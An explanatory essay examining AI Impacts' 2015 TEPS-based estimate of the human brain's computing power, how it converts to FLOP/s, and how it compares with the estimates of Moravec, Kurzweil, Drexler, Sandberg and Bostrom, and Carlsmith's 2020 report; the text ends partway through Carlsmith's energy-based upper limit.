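# AI Impacts' claim that existing hardware may already match the human brain's computing power

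## What did AI Impacts claim, and how did it reach its own estimate?

AI Impacts is a research group that studies how fast artificial intelligence will develop and how it will affect the world. In 2015 the group asked how powerful a computer would have to be to match a human brain, and concluded that such hardware would probably arrive soon and might already exist. A later forecast gave a 30% chance that it was already available at about the cost of a human. Forecasters care about when this happens because, if a shortage of computing power has been holding AI back, progress should come quickly once developers can afford enough to match a brain.

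Katja Grace and Paul Christiano made the estimate while they were doctoral students in the United States. Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker formerly called Open Philanthropy, credited the pair with much of the recent work on forecasting human-level AI. According to ScienceAlert, the project received $49,310 in the summer of 2015 from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risks.

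Neurons, the brain's signalling cells, communicate through brief electrical pulses called spikes. A spike travels along the neuron's output fibre, the axon, and affects other neurons at junctions called synapses. Engineers usually state a computer's speed in floating-point operations per second, or FLOP/s (AI Impacts writes FLOPS). This is the number of additions, multiplications and similar steps on decimal numbers that the computer completes each second. A TFLOP/s is 10^12 FLOP/s and a petaflop/s is 10^15. Estimates of the brain's computing power differ so widely that people compare them in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. For example, 10^16 is three orders of magnitude above 10^13.

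Besides doing arithmetic, a computer has to fetch data from memory and pass it between processors, which in a large machine can take longer than the arithmetic. Traversed edges per second (TEPS) measures how fast a computer moves data. The benchmark builds a huge random graph, which is a set of points (nodes) joined by links (edges), and searches outward from one node. The score is the number of edges the machine follows per second, and a billion TEPS is one GTEPS. The Graph500 list ranks supercomputers by TEPS, as the older TOP500 list ranks them by FLOP/s.

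### The claim from 2015 to 2020

In the earliest version of the claim, a blog post of 4 April 2015, Grace (2015) took other people's estimates of the brain's computing power and calculated what that much computing would cost per hour at 2015 prices. The cost was $3 an hour for the roboticist Hans Moravec's estimate, about 3 × 10^13 FLOP/s after conversion, and $1,000 an hour for the futurist Ray Kurzweil's estimate of 10^16 FLOP/s. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom had estimated the computing power needed to emulate a brain, that is, to run a model of its parts. Meeting their estimates would cost between $100,000 and $1 trillion an hour, depending on the level of detail. Grace concluded that the date of human-level hardware lay somewhere in a "half-century long haze" that had already begun.

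She was cautious about predicting what would follow once hardware matched the brain. The brain might use easy algorithms that somebody with enough hardware would soon get working, or it might have algorithmic secrets that no realistic amount of hardware could replace. She expected the truth to lie in between, so the date when hardware matched the brain would be informative but not decisive. She also noted that if that date had already passed and nothing had happened, hardware could not be overwhelmingly important.

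A month later, on 6 May 2015, AI Impacts published its own estimate in *Brain performance in TEPS* (2015). The group wrote that, if communication is the main bottleneck both for brains and for computers that do a brain's work, existing hardware "can probably already perform at the level of a brain" or, if not, is at most about thirty times too slow. Grace (2015) summarised the estimate the next day in *A new approach to predicting brain-computer parity*. Taking all the estimates together, she thought that human-level hardware would probably be "upon us soon, if it isn't already."

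The reference page compares the brain with the world's best supercomputer at any price, and that machine had cost about $250 million. Grace's post, by contrast, is about when equivalent hardware will cost no more than a well-paid human, which she took to be $100 an hour. At 2015 prices, matching the brain in TEPS cost $4,700 to $170,000 an hour. On the group's "fairly wild guess" that prices fall tenfold every four years, the cost would reach $100 an hour in seven to fourteen years, between 2022 and 2029. Grace pointed out that this was later than the dates implied by Moravec's figure (already past) and Kurzweil's (about four years away). The words "if it isn't already" were therefore based on Moravec's figure rather than AI Impacts' own.

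*Human-level hardware timeline*, which AI Impacts published in December 2017 and last updated in May 2020, defines human-level hardware as hardware that performs as many computations per second as a human brain at a similar cost. AI Impacts gave a 30% chance that such hardware already existed, a 45% chance that it would arrive between then and 2040, and a 25% chance that it would arrive later, but said it was not confident in these figures. The forecast combines hardware prices with two ranges for the brain's computing power. The range with the greater weight, 60%, is the 2015 TEPS estimate converted into FLOP/s, so the forecast depends heavily on the accuracy of that estimate and its conversion.

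### Counting edges in the brain

Nobody can run the Graph500 benchmark on a brain. But a brain is already a graph, with neurons for nodes and synapses for edges, and each time a spike crosses a synapse one could say that the brain has traversed an edge. The estimate is then a single multiplication:

TEPS of the brain = number of synapses × average spikes per second at each synapse

AI Impacts assumed that the brain has 1.8 to 3.2 × 10^14 synapses. The group found it too hard to determine how often a synapse carries a spike, so it substituted the average firing rate of neurons, which it had earlier estimated at 0.1 to 2 spikes per second. Multiplying the two ranges gives 1.8 × 10^13 to 6.4 × 10^14 TEPS, or 18 to 640 trillion. Almost all of that spread comes from the firing rate, which is uncertain by a factor of twenty, while the synapse count is uncertain by a factor of less than two.

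Using the average neuron's firing rate for the average synapse carries a small risk of error. If neurons with many synapses fire more often than neurons with few, the average synapse carries signals more often than the average neuron fires, and the true figure is higher. AI Impacts noted this possibility and left it for later work.

Sequoia, an IBM supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, topped the Graph500 list of November 2014 with 2.3 × 10^13 TEPS. That is slightly above the bottom of the brain's estimated range, and the top is about 28 times higher. "Probably already" is a generous description of this result. Sequoia matched the brain only if the average neuron fires less than about 0.13 times a second, which is at the bottom of the range the group considered plausible. At the midpoint of the TEPS range on a logarithmic scale, about 10^14 TEPS, the brain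 was between four and five times as fast as Sequoia. AI Impacts could fairly say "probably" only of its whole statement, which allowed for a thirtyfold shortfall.

Grace had offered the estimate as a sign that human-level hardware was near, but journalists emphasised the top of the range, which made it seem far away. IEEE Spectrum, the magazine of the main professional body for electrical engineers, ran the story as "Estimate: Human Brain 30 Times Faster than Best Supercomputers", according to the list of incoming links under AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS*. eTeknix used a more cautious title, *Analysing Your Brain Could Be 30 Times Faster Than A Supercomputer*, and gave both ends of the range in the text. ScienceAlert opened by telling readers that the most advanced supercomputers were "only one-thirtieth as powerful as the human brain", and concluded that people would out-think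 robots for some time yet. Further down, the same article correctly reported that the brain was at least as fast as Sequoia and possibly up to 30 times faster.

### Is a spike like a traversed edge?

AI Impacts chose TEPS for practical reasons. Spikes carry most of the brain's long-distance communication, and researchers can count them. The brain's "operations" are hard to count because nobody knows in detail how it represents its computations. An estimate based on communication was also fairly independent of the earlier estimates by Moravec, Kurzweil, and Sandberg and Bostrom.

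AI Impacts gave several reasons for thinking that communication limits the brain. Communication tends to limit large computers, because the connections needed for processors to exchange data quickly grow faster than the number of processors. It also tends to limit programs that do work similar to the brain's. AI Impacts also estimated that the brain uses at least 10% of its energy on communication. That is a lot of energy, but it doesn't show that communication is the limit. Carlsmith (2020), *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a report for Open Philanthropy, gives better support. Joseph Carlsmith found that FLOP/s are often not the bottleneck in AI and brain modelling. He gave the example of a brain simulation whose author could not store all the synapses' settings in memory and had to regenerate the simulated anatomy at every time step.

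Even granting the bottleneck, a spike might carry more information than an edge traversal. Christiano later worked through this point in conversations with Carlsmith, recorded in Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Paul Christiano, Fall 2019-Spring 2020*. Suppose a neuron fires about once a second and the receiving cell can tell the spike's timing to the nearest millisecond. The spike could then have come at any of 1,000 moments, so its timing carries about 10 bits. If the timing mattered to the nearest microsecond, a thousand times finer, the spike would carry about 20 bits. Information grows only with the logarithm of precision, so even a large mistake about timing precision changes the answer by a factor of about two. Christiano also expected the brain's other channels, such as chemicals that diffuse between cells, to carry less information than axons, since the brain would be unlikely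 to use so much energy and volume on axons if it had a better channel.

The two kinds of graph also differ in shape. AI Impacts observed that the largest benchmark graph of the time had about 2 × 10^12 nodes, twenty times as many as the brain has neurons. But it considered the number of edges more important than the number of nodes. Benchmark nodes have 32 links each on average, compared with 3,600 to 6,400 for a neuron. The largest benchmark graph had some 35 trillion edges, and the brain has five to nine times as many synapses. However, the benchmark's edges are random, which makes them hard to follow, while many of the brain's connections are probably local. AI Impacts expected these differences to matter little, though it had not compared the two patterns of connection in depth.

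The count leaves out signals inside neurons, so AI Impacts suggested treating the TEPS figure as a lower bound. A computer that simulated a brain down to its connections and spikes would have to follow at least this many edges per second. As a lower bound, the estimate is reasonable. Its range is wide because it depends on a quantity that neuroscientists could measure better, but the comparison with computers is direct.

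The estimate is also easy to update. NVIDIA reported that a cluster of 8,192 of its H100 chips in a Dallas data centre took first place on the November 2025 Graph500 list with 410 trillion TEPS. That is above most of AI Impacts' range for the brain. A brain would exceed the cluster's score only if its neurons fired more than about 1.3 times a second on average, and AI Impacts' range for that rate goes up to 2. Some of the gain came from software. The June 2025 list includes a run at the same data centre that reached 127 trillion TEPS with 512 nodes (separate computers in the cluster), so the score more than tripled on roughly twice the hardware. NVIDIA credits, among other things, a new method of sending messages directly between chips. Sequoia's score also rose after 2012 with no change of machine, so a TEPS record partly reflects how much work programmers have put into the benchmark.

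### From edges to arithmetic

The estimate is weaker in FLOP/s, the unit most people want. For *The cost of TEPS*, AI Impacts looked up the TOP500 FLOP/s figures for the eight fastest computers on the Graph500 list. Some had used only part of their hardware for the graph benchmark (Tianhe-2 used 6% of its processor cores), so AI Impacts scaled their FLOP/s down to match. The eight machines achieved between 1 and 2 GTEPS per TFLOP/s, with a mean of 1.7 and a median of 1.9.

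AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* applies this ratio to the brain. It gives the mean in the text and then calculates with the median, a slip that changes the result by about a tenth:

18,000 GTEPS ÷ 1.9 GTEPS per TFLOP/s ≈ 9,500 TFLOP/s ≈ 10^16 FLOP/s

640,000 GTEPS ÷ 1.9 GTEPS per TFLOP/s ≈ 337,000 TFLOP/s ≈ 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s

Strictly, this figure is the arithmetic speed of an early-2010s supercomputer that moves as much information as a brain. It is the brain's speed only if brains have the same ratio of arithmetic to communication as those eight machines. AI Impacts wrote that it had not investigated how similar the ratios were likely to be. IBM's Blue Gene/Q design dominated the top of the list the machines came from.

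Christiano defends this step by arguing that if two computers are comparable in communication and you can't measure anything else about them, your median guess should be that they are comparable in other respects too, because it would be strange to hold a strong view about which is better. He also argues that evolution and chip engineers both have to divide energy and space between computing and communicating, and that when two resources complement each other, an even split is sensible under a wide range of conditions. But he acknowledges that the comparison is complicated because the balance in human-built computers has changed over time. The graphics processors (GPUs) that run today's AI do far more computation per unit of communication than traditional processors did. According to Open Philanthropy's notes, he thought traditional ratios would give very low estimates for the brain.

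Newer machines show how much this matters. Frontier, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, reached 1,206 petaflop/s in TOP500 (2024), some 75 times Sequoia's speed at arithmetic. On Graph500's list, with essentially the whole machine at work, it scored 29,655 GTEPS, only a quarter more than Sequoia. Japan's Fugaku, which relies on general-purpose processors without GPUs, has 442 petaflop/s in TOP500 (2026) and 204,068 GTEPS. The same brain, with the same 18 to 640 trillion TEPS, then comes out as follows:

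| Machine that supplies the ratio | GTEPS per TFLOP/s | Implied speed of the brain (FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts' eight supercomputers (median) | 1.9 | 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 |
| Fugaku | 0.46 | 4 × 10^16 to 1.4 × 10^18 |
| Frontier | 0.025 | 7 × 10^17 to 2.6 × 10^19 |

The estimate of the brain's FLOP/s rises by almost two orders of magnitude between these rows only because arithmetic became cheaper and designers built more of it into each machine. AI Impacts had called the ratio between TEPS and FLOP/s approximately consistent, and used it to project that the price of TEPS would fall as fast as the price of FLOP/s. That description was fair for the machines of 2014, but not for later ones.

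Christiano got a much lower number when he compared the brain with a single chip. He put the brain's long-distance traffic at about 10^9 bytes per second and its short-distance traffic at about 10^11. NVIDIA's V100, a GPU then common in AI work, moves about 3 × 10^11 bytes per second off the chip and 10^12 to and from its own memory, which is roughly 300 times the brain's long-distance traffic and 10 times its short-distance traffic. Since the V100 performs about 10^14 FLOP/s, he suggested that the brain's capacity might be comparable or lower, if one knew nothing else about it. That is a hundred to several thousand times below the TEPS conversion, although both come from the same researcher and the same basic idea. Part of the gap probably arises because the TEPS method counts a spike again at each of the thousands of synapses it reaches, while the bandwidth method counts the information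 that travels down the axon once.

Carlsmith included a brief discussion of the communication method in his report, mostly hoping to prompt others to work on it. He wrote that such estimates "may well prove informative, but I haven't vetted them", and he based his own conclusions on other methods.

### The page that people cite

The conversion is the only part of *Brain performance in FLOPS* that is AI Impacts' own work. The rest of the page summarises other people's figures: Sandberg and Bostrom's three emulation estimates, a table of older estimates they had collected, and the researcher Eric Drexler's judgement that the brain's basic functional capacity is below one petaflop/s. AI Impacts says that it has not investigated the matter in detail or substantially reviewed the literature since 2015, and that some of the older estimates "do not appear superficially credible to us".

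AI Impacts has widened its headline range for the brain's computing power. *Costs of human-level hardware* (2015, last updated in September 2017) put it at 10^13.5 to 10^25 FLOP/s, which would then have cost between $2 an hour and $700 billion an hour. *Brain performance in FLOPS* now gives 10^12 to 10^28. AI Impacts' own estimate covers about one and a half of those sixteen orders of magnitude. When someone cites the group for a range of 10^13 to 10^25, the low figure is Moravec's and the high figure is Sandberg and Bostrom's.

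## Why do estimates of the brain's computing power differ by twelve orders of magnitude?

The lowest and highest estimates are of different things. Moravec, at the low end, estimated how much computing power a machine would need to do what the brain does, using any method its programmers could find. Sandberg and Bostrom, at the high end, estimated how much it would need to reproduce the biological processes the brain uses. Reproducing those processes would take far more computing power, so both estimates could be right.

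In *Whole Brain Emulation*, a report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) call the second job emulation. For them, a simulation mimics a system's outward results, while an emulation also mimics the internal chain of cause and effect that produces them. They take the word from computing, where an emulator lets a new computer run an old one's programs by imitating its processor and memory. The emulator leaves out the electrical behaviour of the old circuits, because including it would take much more computing power and the programs would run no better. Nobody knows how much of the brain's biology an emulation could leave out in the same way.

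Grace warned in 2015 that emulating a brain "is different from replicating functionally", but AI Impacts' headline range includes both kinds of estimate.

### Scaling up the retina

Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, started from the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Neuroscientists understand it unusually well, and robot vision programs do a similar job. The retina's output travels to the brain along about a million nerve fibres, each of which signals an edge or a movement in one small patch of the image. Moravec reckoned that the retina processes about ten images a second and that a robot vision program needs about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement. The human brain, at 1,500 cubic centimetres, has about 100,000 times the retina's volume. The calculation is then:

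1,000,000 detections × 10 per second × 100 instructions = 10^9 instructions per second for the retina

10^9 × 100,000 = 10^14 instructions per second for the brain

Moravec wrote the result as 100 million MIPS (millions of instructions per second).

Scaling up from the retina to the whole brain is the least certain step. Moravec put the retina at about 100 million neurons and the brain at 100 billion, so scaling by neurons instead of volume would multiply the retina's figure by only 1,000 and give 10^12. He did scale by neuron count in an earlier version of the argument, described in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, and got 10^13. The computer scientist Ralph Merkle also scaled up the retina, in *Brain limits*, and got 10^12 to 10^14.

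Moravec checked his figure for the brain against chess. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, processed chess moves as fast as a general-purpose computer of 3 million MIPS would, which is a thirtieth of Moravec's figure. He thought Kasparov could plausibly apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. But nobody had measured that fraction, and a different guess would have supported a different figure for the brain.

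To compare Moravec's figure with others, Grace (2015), in *Preliminary prices for human-level hardware*, converted it to FLOP/s. She used a formula that Sandberg and Bostrom had fitted to data on past computers:

millions of FLOP/s = 2.3 × MIPS^0.89

The formula converts Moravec's 100 million MIPS to 3 × 10^13 FLOP/s, the bottom of AI Impacts' 2015 range. It is only a rough guide, because Sandberg and Bostrom found that the ratio between MIPS and FLOP/s varied at least a hundredfold from one computer to another. They thought an exponent of 0.8 was "probably a safe assumption", which would lower Moravec's figure to 6 × 10^12 FLOP/s.

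Moravec's figure is low because it assumes that somebody has already found efficient algorithms for what the brain does. It allows each neuron 1,000 instructions per second, which he called "probably not enough to simulate an actual neuron". He had in mind very efficient programs that imitate the combined work of about a thousand neurons at a time. In a discussion published by Edge, a science website, he wrote that the requirement would rise, "maybe a lot", if the program had to represent every neuron. The programmers' task would then be easier, because with good models of neurons and a wiring diagram of the brain, they could copy it without having to discover those algorithms.

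When Carlsmith re-examined this kind of argument in 2020, he gave it less weight than estimates based on counting the brain's parts. He was unsure how much computing it would take to replicate everything the retina does, and he thought the retina might differ too much from the rest of the brain. By then, researchers had also built neural-network models of how retinal cells respond, and some estimates based on those models are higher. Carlsmith considered these even weaker evidence than estimates based on the visual cortex. One reason for caution is that a more efficient model might do the same job with less computing.

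### Scaling up speech recognition

Drexler used the same method with AI systems in place of the retina. For each system, he estimated what share of a one-petaflop/s computer it needs and what share of the brain does the equivalent work. Baidu's speech recognition system, Deep Speech 2, performs about as well as people and needs around 10^9 FLOP/s, a millionth of such a computer's capacity. Drexler estimated that the equivalent work takes up about a thousandth of the brain. If a thousandth of the brain is equivalent to 10^9 FLOP/s, the whole brain is equivalent to about 10^12 FLOP/s, a thousandth of a petaflop/s.

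His other comparisons, in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), gave similar results, which led him to the figure of less than a petaflop/s that AI Impacts cites.

The conclusion doesn't depend much on the guess of a thousandth. For the speech example to imply a brain of 10^15 FLOP/s, people would have to recognise speech with only a millionth of the brain, or about 100,000 neurons, which is as many as Moravec gave a housefly. It is harder to be sure that the program and the brain are doing equivalent jobs. A transcription program only has to produce text, while a human listener also understands what is said and notices who is talking, their mood and where the voice is coming from. If the thousandth of the brain that Drexler had in mind does much of this other work too, its computing power is equivalent to more than 10^9 FLOP/s.

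### Counting connections

Kurzweil's best-known figure comes from a count of the brain's parts. According to Sandberg and Bostrom's summary of his 1999 estimate, he multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second at each connection, to get 2 × 10^16 calculations per second. He used the same figure, "20 million billion", in Edge's *The Singularity*. His 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* put the requirement at 10^14 to 10^16 for matching the brain's functions and 10^19, at least a thousand times as much, for simulating a particular person.

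The 200 calculations per second have a large effect on the result. AI Impacts' *Neuron firing rates in humans* estimates from the brain's energy budget that the average neuron in the cortex, the brain's outer layer, fires only about 0.16 times a second. With Kurzweil's number of connections, a program that did one calculation each time a spike crossed a connection, and none otherwise, would need about 1.6 × 10^13 calculations per second, which is close to Moravec's figure. A program that recalculated every connection 200 times a second, on a fixed schedule, would need the full 2 × 10^16. Two programs modeling the same neurons could therefore differ by a factor of more than a thousand in the computing they use.

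Merkle counted synapses and also estimated about 10^16 operations per second. His estimate matches Kurzweil's partly by coincidence, because he assumed ten times as many connections and a twentieth of the rate.

Kurzweil has since given a number about 20,000 times lower than his 1999 figure. In a Science Friday interview about his 2024 book, he said he had figured that "about a trillion calculations per second" (10^12) would achieve what humans can do. A remark in an interview deserves less weight than an estimate he worked out in print, but it matches the result of Drexler's speech example.

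### Simulating the biology

Sandberg and Bostrom didn't offer a single figure for the brain. They listed eleven levels of detail at which someone might model it, from broad functional modules at level 1 to quantum interactions between molecules at level 11, and estimated the computing power needed for most of them. AI Impacts uses three:

- Level 4, the spiking neural network, includes every neuron and connection. A typical model neuron adds up its inputs and fires when the total passes a threshold.
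- Level 5, electrophysiology, divides each neuron into thousands of compartments and tracks the voltages, currents and ion concentrations in each one.
- Level 6, the metabolome, adds the concentrations of about a hundred chemicals in each compartment, and uses ten times as many compartments.

These levels came from a workshop that the institute held in Oxford in May 2007. In an informal poll, the consensus among attendees was that an emulation would need a level of detail from 4 to 6. Two participants were more optimistic about simpler models, and two thought that early emulations might need level 8 or 9. The report names thirteen participants, including the economist Robin Hanson and the philosopher Toby Ord. AI Impacts' upper figure of 10^25 FLOP/s is thus the computing power needed for the most detailed level that a small, mixed group of experts agreed might be necessary, rather than a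 measurement of anything in the brain.

The estimates differ because researchers disagree about how much of the brain's detail matters. Sandberg and Bostrom assume that below some scale, detail stops affecting the brain's larger-scale behaviour. Engineers can ignore the individual electrons in a computer, for example, because its logic doesn't depend on them. But in a turbulent fluid, small eddies affect large ones, so nobody can predict the flow without modelling both. Sandberg and Bostrom write that whole brain emulation would be infeasible if brains were like turbulent fluids at every scale. If detail finer than spikes and synapses didn't matter, the figures for levels 5 and 6 would be far too high.

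Each figure is the number of things to model, multiplied by the operations needed to update each one and the number of updates per second. For level 6 the calculation is 10^18 concentrations × 1,000 operations × 10,000 updates per second = 10^25 FLOP/s. Dividing the estimates by 100 billion neurons shows how much work each one allows for a single neuron:

| Estimate | What the computer has to reproduce | Operations per second per neuron | Operations per second for the brain |
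|---|---|---|---|
| Drexler's speech example | The result of a human task | 10 | 10^12 |
| Moravec | The combined work of groups of about 1,000 neurons | 1,000 | 10^14 |
| Kurzweil (1999) | Every connection, 200 times a second | 200,000 | 2 × 10^16 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, level 4 | Spikes and synapses | 10^7 | 10^18 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, level 5 | Voltages and currents inside each neuron | 10^11 | 10^22 |
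| Sandberg and Bostrom, level 6 | Chemical concentrations inside each neuron | 10^14 | 10^25 |

The biggest jump in the table, a factor of 10,000, is between levels 4 and 5, where the model starts to include the inside of the neuron.

Sandberg and Bostrom's table gives 10^18 FLOP/s for level 4, but the inputs they list (10^15 connections, 10 operations each and 1,000 updates per second) multiply to 10^19. The discrepancy makes little practical difference, because the same calculation with AI Impacts' lower synapse count gives about 2 or 3 × 10^18, close to the published number.

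Level 5 is less certain than its single figure suggests. An appendix to the same report estimates the computing power needed to run the Hodgkin–Huxley equations, a standard model of a neuron's electrical behaviour, in 10,000 compartments per neuron. At 1,200 operations per compartment, it gets 1.2 × 10^18 FLOP/s, about ten thousand times less than the 10^22 in the main table. Much of the gap seems to come from a missing unit of time. The main table uses about 1,000 operations per compartment per millisecond. If the appendix's 1,200 operations were also per millisecond, its estimate would be 1.2 × 10^21 FLOP/s.

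Sandberg and Bostrom called their numbers "quite debatable". They were forecasting when brain emulation would become affordable, and a tenfold error would move their dates by only about five years. Someone who wants to know how much computing a brain does needs a more precise estimate.

A side calculation in Sandberg and Bostrom's report shows how different the two questions are. An emulated brain would need a virtual world to live in, and they estimated that a world convincing to all the senses would take several hundred TFLOP/s. They considered this a minuscule part of the total, but it is more than ten times Moravec's estimate for the entire brain, converted to FLOP/s.

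AI Impacts now gives a still wider range, 10^12 to 10^28, whose ends match two entries in Sandberg and Bostrom's list of other people's estimates. The low entry is the bottom of Merkle's range from the retina. The high entry is a 2006 estimate by Jack Tuszynski, which assumes that the brain computes with microtubules, the protein tubes that help give cells their shape, and that each of their building blocks switches state within nanoseconds. The range is therefore so wide partly because some published estimates are speculative.

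### What an emulation needs besides computing power

In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom thought that large-scale brain simulation was most likely to be held back by a lack of raw computing power and a lack of money for facilities to scan brains automatically. They thought that the computers of the time could already simulate the brains of snails, ants and fruit flies in level 5 detail, but that scientists still knew little about how those brains are wired. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) reviewed the field's progress since then and found substantial advances in all three capabilities they say an emulation requires: recording the brain's activity, mapping its structure, and running the resulting model with a body.

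The roundworm *C. elegans* shows that enough computing power and a wiring diagram don't guarantee an emulation. It has only 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986. At Sandberg and Bostrom's level 5 rate of 10^11 FLOP/s per neuron, the worm's nervous system would need about 3 × 10^13 FLOP/s. A V100, the $10,000 GPU that Carlsmith used for comparison, performs about three times that. But Carlsmith reported in 2020 that nobody had built a simulated worm that behaves like the real one across a wide range of situations. Researchers still lacked good enough measurements of what the neurons do.

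## What did Joe Carlsmith's 2020 report find?

Joseph Carlsmith concluded that 10^15 FLOP/s is probably enough to do what a human brain does. That is a tenth of the lowest figure in AI Impacts' estimate. Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, consulted more than 30 experts and wrote the report for Open Philanthropy, which wanted to use evidence about the brain to help predict when advanced AI might arrive. Some of his arguments came from Dario Amodei, then an adviser to Open Philanthropy and now the head of the AI company Anthropic.

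### Enough, or equivalent?

Carlsmith thinks it is unclear what people mean when they ask how many FLOP/s the brain is "equivalent" to, and he explains why with an analogy. Suppose you want to build a brick bridge across a river, and the only bridge you can study is made of steel. Asking how many bricks the steel bridge is equivalent to makes little sense. You could still conclude that 100,000 bricks would be enough to do the job of the steel, but you wouldn't know the smallest number needed, because a better design might use fewer.

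Carlsmith therefore looked for a computing speed, in FLOP/s, that would be enough for a computer to do any cognitive task a human brain can do. His examples include solving a complex software problem within an hour and reviewing a scientific paper within a week. Only the results count, so the computer doesn't have to work like a brain or be conscious. He also assumed that it has enough memory, can move data fast enough, and runs the right software.

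Carlsmith's question falls between Moravec's and that of Sandberg and Bostrom. Like Sandberg and Bostrom, he mostly studied the brain's parts, but he wanted to include only the details that affect how well the brain performs.

### Counting what neurons do

Carlsmith gives most weight to the mechanistic method, which counts the brain's parts and events and assigns each a number of operations. He reasons that a process inside a cell can affect the brain's performance only by changing the signals the cell sends to other cells, so a program that reproduced those signals could ignore the rest of the cell's biology.

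He starts with the number of spikes that arrive at synapses:

10^14 to 10^15 synapses × 0.1 to 1 spikes per second = 10^13 to 10^15 spikes per second

This is the same multiplication that AI Impacts used for TEPS, with a higher maximum for the number of synapses and a lower one for the firing rate. The two estimates aren't independent, because Carlsmith started from AI Impacts' range for the firing rate. He lowered its maximum mainly because spikes use so much energy. The neuroscientist Peter Lennie had calculated that an average of 1.8 spikes per second per neuron would use more energy than the whole brain normally does. Many older estimates assumed about 100. The experts Carlsmith spoke to tended to use 1 to 10, but recordings may overstate the average because they tend to capture the most active cells. If the true average is 10, the upper end of his estimate rises tenfold.

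Carlsmith next estimates how many operations each arriving spike needs. In the simplest model, a spike takes one addition, because it raises or lowers the receiving neuron's voltage by a fixed amount, called the synapse's weight. For the high end, Carlsmith allows 100 operations. The engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar had allowed 40 for the way a spike's effect changes over about 20 milliseconds, and the other 60 are a margin for anything the simple model misses. The range runs from 10^13 × 1 = 10^13 FLOP/s to 10^15 × 100 = 10^17 FLOP/s.

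AI Impacts started from a similar count of spikes but got a higher range because it used about 500 operations per spike, a figure derived from the ratio of arithmetic to communication in supercomputers. Carlsmith used 1 to 100 operations per spike, based on models of synapses.

A program also has to work out when each neuron fires. The brain has thousands of synapses for every neuron, so this might seem to add almost nothing. But a synapse needs attention only when a spike arrives, while the program may have to check each neuron hundreds or thousands of times a second. The cost depends on the model:

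- The simple units in artificial neural networks need about one operation per check. At 100 checks a second, 10^11 neurons need 10^13 FLOP/s.
- A model by the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich, which reproduces many of the firing patterns of real neurons, takes 13 operations per millisecond, or about 10^15 FLOP/s for the brain.
- The Hodgkin–Huxley equations, applied to each neuron as a single compartment, take 120 operations per tenth of a millisecond, or about 10^17 FLOP/s. Carlsmith thinks this is more detail than the brain's tasks require.

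The computation needed for learning is harder to estimate, because neuroscientists don't agree on how the brain learns. In one classic family of models, a synapse grows stronger or weaker depending on the activity of the neurons on either side of it, and each update takes perhaps three to five operations. Gradient descent, the usual way to train artificial neural networks, takes about twice as much computation as running a network without training it. Some learning methods would take far more, but Carlsmith had not heard anyone argue that the brain uses them. He also notes that many of the physical changes involved in learning are slow. In one study of adult mice, only 3% to 5% of the small outgrowths where synapses form appeared or disappeared over two weeks. He allows up to 100 operations per spike for learning.

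| Part of the estimate | Number of events or cells | Operations allowed | FLOP/s for the brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spikes crossing synapses | 10^13 to 10^15 spikes per second | 1 to 100 per spike | 10^13 to 10^17 |
| Deciding when to fire | 10^11 neurons | 100 to 10^6 per neuron per second | 10^13 to 10^17 |
| Learning | 10^13 to 10^15 spikes per second | Less than 1 to 100 per spike | Less than 10^13 to 10^17 |

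Adding the rows would raise the total by a factor of about three at most, a difference Carlsmith ignores because the inputs are so rough. The rows also agree more closely than the evidence justifies because, he says, he did not analyse them independently. He began with one operation per spike and then noted that an extra factor of 10 to 100 would cover various complications.

### Signals he leaves out

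The brain also has other signals, and some of them clearly matter. Carlsmith thinks they probably would not add much to a computing budget that already covers spikes and learning, because most are slower, rarer or less precise than spikes. For example, neurons release small proteins called neuropeptides, but it may take about 400 spikes to release a single packet, and the proteins then drift towards whole groups of cells. Glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells, are about as numerous as neurons, so they would roughly double the budget if each needed as much computing as a neuron, but by one estimate each uses only about 3% as much energy.

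His case is weaker for electrical synapses, which pass current directly from one neuron to another. They are fast and precise, and one expert suggested that a program would have to update them at every time-step. If each step lasted a millisecond, they would account for most of the estimated computation unless they were about a thousand times rarer than ordinary synapses. Carlsmith leaves them out mainly because neuroscientists seem to regard them as minor.

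### Checking the range against machine vision

Carlsmith also applies Moravec and Drexler's approach, which he calls the functional method, to the visual cortex, which processes signals from the eyes. EfficientNet-B2, a neural network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories about as accurately as people do, needs 10^9 operations per image. People can recognise about ten images a second, and at that speed the network needs 10^10 FLOP/s.

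To scale this up, Carlsmith has to guess what share of the brain does the same job. He also has to guess how much larger the network would have to be to match people fully, since it fails on some images that people find easy and knows fewer categories. His guesses give three estimates:

| Estimate | Share of the brain doing the job | Extra computing to match people | FLOP/s for the brain |
|---|---|---|---|
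| Low | 0.1% to 1% | 10 times | 10^13 to 10^14 |
| Middle | 0.01% to 0.1% | 100 times | 10^15 to 10^16 |
| High | 0.003% to 0.03% | 1,000 times | 3 × 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 |

The results are close to the mechanistic range but support it only weakly. Carlsmith calls the inputs "very made-up" and doubts that the share of the brain is a meaningful quantity. He compares it to asking "what fraction of a horse's legs does a wheelbarrow automate?" The visual cortex also does much besides naming objects. In mice, for example, its activity reflects the animal's own movements.

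### An upper limit from energy

The limit method starts from the brain's energy use, about 20 watts. Landauer's principle, a result in physics, sets a minimum on the energy needed to erase one bit of information. The minimum is k × T × ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At body temperature, 310 kelvin, the calculation is:

1.38 × 10^-23 × 310 × 0.69 ≈ 3 × 10^-21 joules per bit

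20 joules per second ÷ 3 × 10^-21 joules per bit ≈ 7 × 10^21 bits erased per second

An ordinary computer operation on two 8-bit numbers gives one 8-bit result, so it erases at least 8 bits. A perfectly efficient computer that used as much power as the brain could therefore perform about 10^21 such operations per second.

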